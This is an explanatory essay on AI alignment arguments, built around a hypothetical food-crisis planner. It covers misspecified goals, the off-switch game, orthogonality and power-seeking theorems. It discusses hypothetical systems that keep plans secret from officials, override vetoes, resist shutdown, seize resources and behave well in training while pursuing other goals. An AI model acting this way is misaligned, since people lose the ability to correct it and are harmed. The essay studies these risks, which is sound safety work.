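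Pinker does not claim that intelligence supplies good goals. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes him as writing that "the goals are extraneous to the intelligence itself", which is close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. On his view, the safeguards have to come from people, so his optimism depends on how well they foresee what a system might do. They would certainly think to ban killing, but they might not think to ban delaying food deliveries or narrowing the definition of hunger. Capable economists devised the common poverty measures, yet all these measures improve when a poor person dies.

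### Knowing what people meant

Rob Bensinger of MIRI had already answered this kind of objection in a 2013 essay about a genie that knows what people meant but doesn't care. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) explains that the genie cares very much about the objective people gave it, but not at all about what they had in mind.

People can understand the process that created them without wanting to serve its purpose. A MIRI research agenda, which Barnett also quotes, gives the example of contraception. Natural selection "intended" sex to be pleasurable only for the sake of reproduction, but people who learn this do not start to abhor contraceptives.

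Bensinger also considered the obvious remedy of telling the system to adopt better values once it is clever enough to understand them. But a programmer with an imperfect understanding of human values has to write that instruction at the start. If the programmer defines "better values" slightly wrong, the system will pursue that definition. It may later understand exactly what the programmer meant, but nothing in it will make it switch.

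In the food crisis, a system whose only objective is to minimise the number of hungry people would still prefer killing them to importing food, even if it knew exactly what the officials meant. It would use this knowledge only to predict what the officials would do. Since they would try to stop the killing, it might keep the plan secret. A system whose objective is to do what the officials meant would use the same knowledge to rank killing last.

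Both sides therefore agree that the system would know what people intended, but they disagree about whether that intent is part of its objective or only another fact about the world. Loosemore imagines a machine that treats its written goal as an attempt to express what people intended, so it can accept corrections, while Bensinger imagines one that treats the written goal as the final standard. Both machines could be equally good at reaching goals, so the difference has to come from how people build them.

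### The hidden complexity of wishes

Yudkowsky explains in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* why he thinks it is hard to put the intent into the objective. He uses an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind. It contains a tiny time machine that keeps resetting time until a chosen outcome occurs.

A man in a wheelchair has an elderly mother trapped in a burning building. He shows the pump her photo and asks it to get her as far as possible from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If he had ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a second-storey window and broken her neck. The pump also avoids any future in which the user presses its Regret Button, so as the man reaches for the button, a burning beam falls and crushes him.

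The pump cannot misunderstand a wish because it has no understanding. The wish sounded safe only because a human rescuer would never consider blowing up the building. The man wanted his mother alive, unburned, free of trauma and still in touch with the people she knew. He would have accepted the family dog's death to save her, but not another person's. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." Describing that morality takes a finite amount of information, but he sees no reason to think the amount is small.

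The officials in the food crisis also want much more than they ask for. They want people to be alive and fed, and they would object if the system forced families from their homes, used up next year's seed or fed everyone intravenously.

In a 2024 note, Yudkowsky complained that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to find human values hard to understand. He says the essay is about how much a machine would have to value, not what it could predict.

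His conclusion may still demand too much. A clerk can safely carry out an order to buy grain without sharing the minister's whole morality. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* makes the related argument that the motivations that matter most for an AI to follow instructions safely are those that lead it to reject options for rogue behaviour. Such a system can safely have more flaws in its values than one that pursues long-term goals of its own. In the food crisis, it could be wrong about the value of the family dog and do little harm, as long as it reliably turned down plans to kill people, deceive officials or seize control. This requires less than a whole morality, but the system would have to recognise such plans even in forms that nobody had described to it.

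### What language models changed

The machines in these stories follow instructions without common sense. In a 2017 talk, Nate Soares of MIRI described the scene in the film *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse orders a magical broom to fill a cauldron and it overflows. He called the scene "pretty realistic" for a fictional depiction of AI.

Large language models, which learn from human writing, turned out to interpret ordinary instructions well. For example, someone who asks one for help with a food shortage does not need to add that the hungry should survive.

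Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that this should have made MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He granted that they had never expected AI to lack an understanding of human values. But he thought they had expected it to be very hard to produce an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. He thought GPT-4, then a leading language model, was well on the way to providing one. People could ask it whether an outcome was good, and it would usually give a sensible answer that they could inspect. It also generally did what he intended rather than what he literally said. Barnett did not claim that GPT-4 cared about human values, or that the whole problem was solved.

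In a comment on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky wrote that getting something into an AI's predictions is different from getting it into its preferences. He said better predictions help about as much as smoother ball bearings help someone trying to build a perpetual motion machine. He thought shaping preferences was already hard and that the complexity of human values made it harder. Barnett answered that Yudkowsky had misrepresented him, since he had never said MIRI expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding people.

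Another reader restated the dispute in terms that Barnett accepted. Human values are a small target that a system is unlikely to hit by chance, but a language model might make the target easy to describe, because a few lines of code could tell a system to ask GPT what is good. One critic objected that "dial a random phone number and ask" is just as short and solves nothing. Others thought the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slow and knows little about the decision, whereas a language model could be part of the planner and share all its information.

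In the food crisis, GPT-4's answer would be that killing 20 million people is wrong, so asking it would help if the planner let that answer overrule the plan. Even then, a planner that searched millions of plans for the highest-rated one might find a bad plan that GPT-4 had mistakenly rated highly. This is the problem of extreme solutions again, with GPT-4's rating as the objective.

A further comment on Barnett's post explains why understanding could improve without concern for people improving too. A system that has false beliefs or reasons badly about chemistry or economics will fail at many tasks, and training will tend to correct these errors. But a system that places no value on human welfare can predict the harvest just as well as one that does.

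Another reader objected that developers choose what training rewards. If half of the training examples reward decent behaviour, a system that behaves badly loses as much as one that gets its facts wrong. The first commenter replied that this might not select for the right goal. A system that only wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that pleasing its developers will help it do so, would behave well throughout training. Developers could not tell it apart by its scores from a system that had the intended goal.

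A similar difficulty applies to the hope that values become easier to specify as models learn more. One reader pointed out that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including unwanted ones. The intended goal's simplicity matters only relative to that of other goals that would produce the same behaviour in training.

The good behaviour of language models is still evidence. Another commenter asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them, and nobody in the exchange had a test to settle this. Barnett's evidence weakens the worry that an AI will misread a plain request, but it does less to rule out a system that reads the request correctly and pursues something else. Developers also train many systems on measured scores, such as whether a program passes its tests, so a system could learn to raise the score by means it knows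 its developers would reject.

### A system that is unsure of its objective

Russell's proposed robot learns from people's behaviour, and its objective is to satisfy their preferences, whatever these turn out to be. Researchers call this an assistance game. Nobody has to write down a whole morality for it, just as nobody has to write a rule for recognising cats if a system can learn from pictures of them.

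For example, the system in the food crisis might consider slaughtering the country's cattle so that people can eat the grain the animals would have eaten. At first, it assigns equal probability to people welcoming this plan and finding it ruinous. Then it learns that villages culled their herds during the last drought. If such culling is nine times as likely in a country that would welcome the plan as in one that would find it ruinous, the probability that people would welcome it rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

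Let the plan be worth +10 if people would welcome it and −100 if they would find it ruinous. If the system carries it out at once, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -1$$

This is worse than doing nothing, which is worth 0. The system could also propose the plan and let a well-informed person veto it. The person would allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so the expected value is

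$$0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 0 = 9$$

Russell and his colleagues studied this choice as the off-switch game, in which the person's veto consists of switching the machine off. If $U$ is the value of the plan to people, the general result is

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U, 0)] \geq \max(\mathbb{E}[U], 0)$$

The left side is the value of waiting for a person who knows $U$ and always picks the better of carrying out the plan and doing nothing. The right side is the best the system can do alone, when it has to decide using the average of $U$.

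Russell (2016), in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, criticises people who say we can just switch dangerous machines off, "as if superintelligent machines are too stupid to think of that possibility". A machine in the off-switch game can foresee being switched off and still leave the switch alone, because the person at the switch has information it needs.

### When the system stops asking

The benefit of waiting shrinks as the system becomes more confident that its plan is good.

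| Probability that the plan is ruinous | Value of acting at once | Value of allowing a veto | Gain over the best choice without a veto |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | −1 | 9 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 8.9 | 9.9 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 9.89 | 9.99 | 0.1 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If the delay reduces the value of the outcome by 0.5, the system will wait when it estimates the probability of ruin at 0.01 but not when it estimates it at 0.001. Acting at once would be fine if the lower estimate were justified. But if the real probability were 0.1, acting at once would have an expected value of −1, and the system would still not wait.

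Learning more about people doesn't necessarily fix this. The system still needs a rule for turning what it observes into an objective, and if that rule is wrong, more evidence may only make it confident in the wrong answer. Barnett quotes an Arbital passage suggesting that such a rule could be much simpler than a full description of human values, but adding that as of 2017 every formal proposal had quickly failed.

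Suppose the officials can also make mistakes, and give the wrong answer 10% of the time whether the plan is good or bad. When the probability of ruin is 0.1, asking them is still worth 7.1, far more than doing nothing. When the probability is 0.01, asking is worth 8.81 and acting at once is worth 8.9, so the system acts without asking. If the officials veto the plan anyway, the system raises its estimate of the probability of ruin to only about 0.08. The plan still has a positive expected value, so the system has a reason to ignore the veto.

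If the officials never made mistakes but the system believed they were wrong 10% of the time, it would reason in the same way and override a correct veto. A system that thought the officials infallible would also be dangerous, because it would take their approval as proof that a plan was good, even if they had failed to notice that the plan's delivery schedule would cause a famine.

The system also has to treat a veto as evidence about the plan. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump treats a press of the Regret Button as the bad outcome itself, so stopping the user from pressing it works as well as giving him nothing to regret. A system that was rewarded for every plan officials did not veto would have the same reason to mislead them or keep them away from the switch.

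Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* says one advantage of an AI built for limited tasks is that it could question its user before and during the work. This works only if the system recognises that an instruction is ambiguous. A system already certain that people only wanted the number of hungry people to fall would have no reason to ask.

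## Whether better reasoning leads to better goals

The safeguards discussed so far depend on developers giving a system the right objective or limits. Some philosophers hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would need less help. If it were planning to kill 20 million people to reduce the number of hungry people, it might question that goal, reject it, and adopt a better one. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies that intelligence alone doesn't guarantee such a change.

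### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, and claims that, with a few exceptions, every point on it represents a possible agent. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He also notes that this claim concerns what is logically possible, so it doesn't imply that developers could easily give a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability in almost every field, whatever goal they chose.

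People often take the orthogonality thesis to claim more than it does. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that intelligent systems with bad goals are possible from the claim that they are likely. It also describes a more extreme claim, that intelligence and goals are unrelated. If that were true, and only a tiny share of possible goals were compatible with human survival, almost any superintelligent system would be a disaster. In the author's poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people answered that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is possible. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that people use the thesis's name for very different claims.

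There is a fairly strong case that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could physically exist, as Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence*. But this is little evidence of what people will build. Most developers want systems that are good for people, so if goals that are good for people are about as easy to build in as any others, most intelligent systems may have them. The essay on the forum also suggests that a system might not be able to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls a complete separation of intelligence and values highly unrealistic, and traces the idea to classical decision theory, which treats an agent's knowledge and its preferences as independent variables.

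These are reasons to doubt that brilliant systems with terrible goals are common, but they don't rule them out. In the food crisis, officials couldn't conclude that a system was safe just because it was intelligent. To estimate the danger, they would have to know how its developers made it.

### Why beliefs might not change goals

The thesis draws support from the 18th-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. The belief that a famine is killing children will move someone who wants children to live. A system that only wants the number of hungry people to be low could hold the same belief and treat it as information about that number.

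*AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) explains why such a system would rarely change its final goal. Its example is a machine that makes paperclips and considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. To decide, the machine needs a standard for comparing goals, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. The system in the food crisis would be in the same position if it considered giving weight to human life. If it made that change, it would choose the new farming method over removal and leave more people hungry, so the change would be a mistake by its current standard.

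A system usually has reason to keep its goals, but it may have reason to change them when others can see them. Bostrom points out that partners might refuse to deal with an agent unless they could verify that it valued keeping its promises, so the agent could gain by adopting that value. Häggström imagines a powerful machine that threatens to smash a weaker, paperclip-making AI unless it switches to preserving ecosystems, and offers it a mountain of paperclips if it agrees. The AI switches because this leads to more paperclips.

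Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs motivate by themselves. A system could have a stronger desire that overrode those beliefs, or it could be highly intelligent without ever forming them.

### The Kantian view

Immanuel Kant disagreed with Hume and held that reason itself gives every rational agent moral obligations. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard has defended a modern version of this view. A simplified Kantian argument about the food crisis runs as follows.

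1. A rational agent acts for reasons.
2. Whatever counts as a reason for one agent counts as a reason for any other agent in the same position.
3. No agent can consistently accept that everyone may kill whoever stands in the way of their goals, since this would allow others to kill it.
4. A highly intelligent system is a rational agent in this sense.

Therefore the system recognises that it must not kill people, and acts accordingly.

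The claim about consistency is most convincing for agents that value their own survival. The system in the food crisis could accept that anyone may destroy it if this reduces hunger. *Superintelligence as superethical* (Petersen, 2016) repeats a similar problem that Allan Gibbard raised for Korsgaard. It seems possible to imagine a perfectly coherent version of Caligula, the cruel Roman emperor, who aims to maximise suffering.

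A Kantian could answer that neither Caligula nor the system is fully rational. But Bostrom's thesis is about intelligence, which doesn't require full rationality. The hungry would then be no safer, because the Kantian argument would not apply to that system.

### Petersen's argument from unfinished goals

Petersen thinks ethical behaviour could arise in another way. He starts by arguing that a complicated goal is difficult to spell out in full. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. In the food crisis, someone would have to say whether a person who skips lunch is hungry and whether killing a hungry person counts as ending their hunger. Since programmers can't answer every question like this in advance, the system has to work out part of its final goal for itself.

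Petersen argues that a system can revise its final goal by looking for the set of beliefs and goals that fit together best, without treating any of them as beyond revision. This is his answer to the objection that such a revision is either arbitrary or guided by a deeper standard, which would then have been the system's real final goal all along. People seem to do something like what Petersen describes when they work out what they really want. Scrooge, for example, comes to value good cheer over money, and we think he has learned something.

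Petersen then argues that coherence leads towards ethics, first because an agent's plans have to fit the goals of its future selves. He borrows an example from Sharon Street about a woman who, like Parfit's man, doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. She books a painful operation for a Tuesday to save money on the anaesthetic. But she knows she will want to cancel when the day comes, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her to the hospital. Street describes her as a person at war with herself.

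Software can copy itself, so there is no sharp line between its future self and a successor. A coherent system would therefore try to make its goals fit with those of its successors. Petersen extends this reasoning back to the system's designers, and then to other people whose goals are connected with theirs. A system that tries to reconcile all these goals is plausibly doing ethical reasoning. In the food crisis, it would see that people want less hunger because they want to live well, and drop the plan to kill them.

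The step back to the designers is hard to accept, because the system could learn what officials meant by "hungry" without wanting what they wanted. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligent systems will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He finds each claim plausible, but all of them have to be true. For comparison, five independent claims that are each 79% likely have about a 31% chance of all being true.

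He also admits that the argument may not apply to goals simple enough to write down in full. If officials defined a hungry person as a living person who eats fewer than 1,800 kilocalories a day, the system might have nothing left to work out.

### Whether the risk argument confuses two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first claim is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. Its second claim, called orthogonality, is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. Müller and Cannon accept both claims, but think the first is about general intelligence, the whole range of human abilities at a higher level, which a system would need to escape human control. They think the second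 is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal.

The case for existential risk from AI often combines two claims. The first is that AI could become superintelligent and escape human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. In "Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality: Can We Have It Both Ways?", Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that no single kind of intelligence makes both claims true. People can reflect on their goals and revise them, so a system with greater general intelligence should be able to do the same. A system with only instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve the goals it is given, might resemble a chess program, which plays superbly but can't take into account anything beyond the board. An adult playing chess with a child can step back from the game and decide to let the child win.

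Müller and Cannon use a vastly improved program for the board game Go to illustrate the problem. In the usual scenarios, the program could work out that it would win if it robbed a bank and bribed its opponent, or that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it never concludes that some things are more important than winning at Go. This limit on what it can think seems arbitrary to Müller and Cannon.

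Häggström replies that the program can consider moral claims and reject them. More intelligence makes someone less likely to believe that the moon is green cheese, because the claim is false. Likewise, the program correctly rejects the claim that killing everyone is bad if "bad" means "leads to fewer wins". If "bad" means "reduces the balance of pleasure over suffering", the program can accept the claim and carry on, because its only goal is to win.

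In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung also separates ability from motive, arguing that a superintelligent system might write excellent ethics papers and be able to reconsider its goal, yet have no reason to change it. Müller and Cannon would point out that people do change their goals. Dung answers that people's basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, stay the same, and that machines may differ from people.

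Müller and Cannon seem right that a system able to outwit a government could also think about ethics. But some people revising their goals shows only that intelligent agents can do so. Müller and Cannon also accept that a highly capable instrumental system could cause significant damage, even if the argument about extinction fails. A system that controlled a country's food distribution might be able to starve 20 million people without being superintelligent.

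### Discovering that killing is wrong and caring about it

A system that does not care about people could reason its way out of a plan to kill them only if it discovered that killing them is wrong and that discovery motivated it to stop.

Häggström lists three claims that would together ensure that better reasoning leads to better goals. Moral realism holds that there are objective moral truths. Moral cognitivism, in the form he needs, holds that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them. Moral internalism holds that any such agent that knows them will act on them.

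All three are controversial. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, while 45% favoured externalism, the view that someone can make a moral judgement without being motivated by it. If these opinions were unrelated, about 27% would favour both realism and internalism. The real share is probably lower, since Dung expects realists to lean more towards externalism. The share of philosophers who favour a view is not the probability that it is true, but this much disagreement makes it risky to rely on realism and internalism both being true.

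Dung also argues that internalism would not protect anyone. Internalists accept that a professor of moral philosophy could give excellent ethical advice and feel no urge to follow it, but they deny that such a professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. If a superintelligent system announced that killing was wrong and then killed everyone, a strict internalist would conclude that it had never made a genuine moral judgement. Weaker forms of internalism apply only to agents that are, for instance, psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

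An internalist could reply that Häggström's argument is about knowing moral truths, not just saying the right words. But if nobody can know that killing is wrong without caring about it, then intelligence may not be enough to acquire that knowledge, and a system that starts out not caring may never learn that killing is wrong.

Concern for people might develop alongside intelligence. Dung discusses Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to the moral features of a situation and learning to respond to its other features depend on each other. If so, a highly intelligent system would by default have moral abilities, and developers might be unable to remove them without damaging its other abilities. Dung answers that moral abilities still don't guarantee moral goals. He adds that developers can already train systems to become very good at obtaining almost any reward, including points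 in a video game. Some of these systems move in circles forever because this collects points. He leaves open whether such training could produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence.

Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea of treating a system's changing goal as a path through the space of all goals. The path could end almost anywhere if orthogonality is right, but it always ends at the goal that true morality prescribes if the three moral claims are right. A middle position is also possible. There could be a limited number of end points, some good for people and some not, and then developers would have to start the system on a path that led to a good one.

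In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) examined criticisms of orthogonality and of instrumental convergence, an idea Bostrom shares with the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. These criticisms involved contradictions that arise when goals refer to themselves, a challenge from physics, moral realism and the messiness of human motives. Häggström judged them "far from conclusive", but thought they called for caution about any prediction based on the theory.

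### What a moral system would do about the food crisis

*Against Coercion* (2026) points out that a system that discovered the true morality and cared about it would follow it even if its designers didn't want it to. Whether the system would spare the hungry depends on which moral theory is true.

Utilitarians judge actions by their effects on wellbeing. Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's wellbeing, while average utilitarianism divides the total by the number of people. If each well-fed person in the food crisis has a wellbeing of 10 and each hungry person has 2, the probabilities used earlier give the plans the following scores.

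| Plan | Expected total (millions) | Expected average among the living |
|---|---:|---:|
| Do nothing | 840 | 8.4 |
| Imports | 976 | 9.76 |
| New farming | 998.4 | 9.984 |
| Removal | 800 | 9.998 |

Total utilitarianism ranks removal last, below even doing nothing, because a hungry person's life still has some value. Average utilitarianism ranks it first, because killing the worst-off raises the average among those who remain. An average utilitarian can avoid this result by counting everyone who was alive at the start and giving the dead a wellbeing of 0, which lowers the average for removal to about 8, the worst of the four. Kanbur and Mukherjee corrected poverty statistics in much the same way.

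Total utilitarianism has no rule against killing, however, so it could require the death of the merchant who had locked away food for 5,000 people. Häggström recalls a more extreme case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If only pleasure and suffering count morally, and a superintelligent system acts on this truth, it would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so it would kill us all. Bostrom suggests a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is used to produce pleasure.

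A rights-based view would forbid removal whatever the totals, but versions of it differ on the peaceful plans. Nozick considered taxes on earnings to be on a par with forced labour, so his version could forbid taxing people to pay for grain. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, recognises a right to be free from hunger. A system that respected both this right and the right to life could not kill the hungry or let them starve.

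### Hardin's lifeboat ethics

The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in *Lifeboat Ethics* (1974) that rich countries should let some people starve. He compared each rich country to a lifeboat with 50 people aboard and room for 60, surrounded by 100 swimmers. Hardin would take nobody, because taking everyone would sink the boat, and taking ten would use up its safety margin and require someone to choose the ten.

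Hardin applied this to food aid. He argued that without aid, famine would cut a poor country's population back to what its land could support, whereas aid lets the population keep growing and makes the next famine worse. Suppose that imported grain saved 20 million people now but led to 30 million deaths later. A system with the goal of minimizing deaths would refuse the grain. Hardin did not propose killing anyone, but the 20 million would still die.

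The main objection is that Hardin's prediction about population was wrong. Birth rates tend to fall as fewer children die, more girls go to school and families become less poor. Bangladesh had a famine in the year his essay appeared, and then received large amounts of food aid. Women there had nearly seven children on average in the early 1970s and now have about two. Aid was not the only cause, and family planning programmes played a large part. But the fall shows that keeping people alive doesn't have to lead to a bigger famine later. Food supplies can also grow, unlike the number of seats in a lifeboat.

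Hardin's mistake was largely factual, so better reasoning could have corrected it without changing his values. A system that shared his concern for future generations but understood population better would have sent the grain.

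## Why harming people could serve many different goals

In the food crisis, the system targets people because killing them lowers the number who are hungry. People could also be harmed because they are in the way of a goal that has nothing to do with them. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) cites Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, who speculated that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build computers that search for a proof.

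Giving more weight to the deaths of hungry people would not remove this kind of danger. If the officials in the food crisis changed the objective so that killing their own citizens never helped, taking farmland across the border might still help, because its owners don't appear in the objective. Stopping anyone from switching the system off before the harvest might help too.

### Survival and resources

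Omohundro (2008) argues in *The Basic AI Drives* that, without special precautions, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", even if nobody programs them.

For a system that only wants paperclips, the argument for self-preservation runs as follows.

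1. The system carries out the plan that it expects to produce the most paperclips.
2. It expects the world to contain more paperclips if it keeps running than if someone destroys it.
3. Therefore, other things equal, it prefers plans in which it keeps running.

The system doesn't need to fear death to try to preserve itself. Like Häggström's paperclip machine, it would also usually resist a change to its goal. A similar argument applies to acquiring resources.

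1. Energy, matter, money and computing power allow a system to do things it otherwise couldn't.
2. It can leave spare resources unused, so free resources never worsen the best result it can reach.
3. For most goals, some of the new actions would improve that result.
4. Therefore, other things equal, it prefers plans that bring it more resources.

Neither argument depends on the final goal being paperclips, so Bostrom expects agents with very different final goals to share these instrumental goals. He also expects them to seek better technology and greater intelligence.

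But the condition "other things equal" matters a great deal. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow imagines a system whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or inventing new technology would only delay the delivery.

The arguments so far are not about people, so they imply violence only when combined with two further claims. The first is that people use resources the system could use, such as land and electricity, and are themselves made of useful matter. The second is that people can interfere, for example by switching the system off. Bostrom makes both claims about a system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of pi, writing in a passage Gallow quotes that human beings "might constitute potential threats" and certainly constitute physical resources.

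Different people would be at risk under each of these claims. A system that sought only resources could ignore anyone who had nothing worth taking. A system trying to prevent interference might attack people who owned nothing, but it would have no reason to attack anyone who couldn't or didn't want to stop it. It could also protect itself without violence, for instance by keeping a copy in another country.

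### When an agent takes resources from a place it doesn't care about

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares turned the argument about resources into a mathematical model. They divide the universe into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. Some actions are possible only if the agent has put the right resources into that region. Actions can consume resources or produce new ones, and the agent can use resources gained in one region in another.

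The agent scores the final state of each region and adds up the scores. It picks the strategy with the highest total among those it has the resources to carry out. It is indifferent to a region if every state of that region gets the same score.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a "cheap lunch" if it always returns the resources put into it and at some point yields more. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later pay it back. Suppose people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent. The agent is certain to do something there that yields resources if three conditions hold:

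- The region offers a cheap lunch.
- The agent can afford it alongside its plans elsewhere.
- The resources gained make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could reach without them.

The result also covers an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. Let $u$ be the best score it can reach elsewhere without the region's resources, $v$ the score it can reach with them, and $\Delta$ the largest difference that the region's own state can make to its total. The agent will take resources from the region if

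$$v > u + \Delta$$

For example, let $u$ be 100 and $v$ be 130. An indifferent agent, with a $\Delta$ of 0, takes the resources, and so does an agent with a $\Delta$ of 20. If $\Delta$ is 50, we can't infer from the theorem what the agent will do.

An agent could satisfy the theorem without hurting anyone, for example by taking only the energy from a single solar panel on an empty roof. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy universe to show how an agent might use up all the resources in a region. Each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also use one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the number of 1s, with some regions weighted more than others.

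Suppose people live in a region whose bits are 0110 and like it that way, and the only other region is 0000. If the agent gives the people's region no weight, it burns all four bits there and uses the energy to turn the other region into 1111. If it gives the people's region twice the weight of the other, it turns that region into 1111 instead. In both cases, the people lose the pattern they wanted. Giving their region weight protects them only if the agent also values what they want there.

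The model weakens two common reasons for optimism. Its agent trades only as long as trading gains it more than taking the resources by force or other means, so machines might not cooperate just because trade is useful for almost any goal, as some writers expect. An agent that could harvest the asteroid belt might also harvest the Earth. Others expect machines to leave people alone because space contains far more energy than the Earth, but they would have to show that taking the Earth's resources would leave the agent worse off.

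Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds on average about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living things, so burning every living thing would yield only as much energy as about ten days of sunlight. An agent that planned for centuries would therefore care much more about the land than about the bodies of the people on it, and whether it killed them would depend mostly on whether they were in the way.

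The model makes the agent more or less omniscient, and it has no good way to represent rivals who fight back. The agent's score depends only on how the regions end up, so violence itself cannot lower it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, adds that the result for indifferent agents is plausible but hardly new. His example is that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning. He thinks the model gives no reason to expect designers to build a system that cares so little about people. They could give the region where people live a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it.

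Placing a large weight on the region would stop the agent from using it for resources, but in the toy universe the agent would still change 0110 into 1111. Thorstad's remedy therefore also requires designers to describe what people value in the region, or to give the agent a rule against catastrophic trade-offs. He suggests several such rules, including an instruction to ignore any action that people would probably judge morally catastrophic.

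### Why keeping options open is often the best policy

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) modeled an agent that moves between states, rather than a world divided into regions. The agent receives a reward in each state. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy earns the highest total reward. They asked what optimal policies have in common when we don't know which states carry high rewards.

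Suppose an agent can go left or right. Going left leads to one end state, A, where it stays forever. Going right leads to a junction where it can choose one of three end states, B, C or D. The agent maximizes its average reward in the long run, so it goes to the end state with the highest reward.

There are 24 ways to assign four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, to the four end states. The highest reward is at A in six of these and at B, C or D in the other 18, so the agent goes right in three quarters of cases. If A means that someone has shut the agent down, the agent avoids shutdown in those 18 cases, even though none of the rewards was designed to make it want to survive.

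Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In symbols,

$$\text{power}(s) = \frac{1-\delta}{\delta}\ \mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s) - R(s)\big]$$

Here $s$ is the agent's current state, and $R$ is a function that assigns a reward to every state. $V_R^*(s)$ is the highest total reward the agent can collect from $s$ onwards. The discount factor $\delta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much a reward at the next step counts relative to the same reward now. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent can no longer influence the reward for its current state. It then averages over possible reward functions, and the fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as $\delta$ approaches 1.

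If every reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the agent's power at A is 1/2, the average of one such number. At the junction it is 3/4, the average of the highest of three. Going right therefore gives the agent more power.

This matters only if the agent looks ahead. If it cared only about its next reward, it would compare A with the junction, and each would be equally likely to have the higher reward. Long-range planning, which is supposed to make an intelligent system peaceful, also makes options valuable to it.

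The original result applies only to optimal policies, and no real system acts perfectly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended it to the much wider range of decision-making procedures that can be redirected towards different outcomes by changing their settings. These include any procedure that depends only on the expected utility of outcomes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) applies the extended theory to trained systems and predicts that they will tend to seek power for most reward functions, but only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

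### From keeping options to disempowering people

Three quarters of possible rewards favour going right, but this doesn't mean that a real system has a 75% chance of resisting shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this with his own choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her, which he values at 1 and −100. If he adds blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500, there are again 24 ways to assign the four values to the four acts, and 18 of them make a crime the best choice. He is still unlikely to commit one, because his upbringing made some assignments far more probable than others, and adding crimes to the list doesn't change that.

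Developers also choose what training rewards, so they don't draw a system's goals at random. Thorstad thinks a superintelligent system would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. This is a good reason not to treat the count as a probability, but a weaker reason to expect safe goals, because a system could behave well throughout training without having the intended goal.

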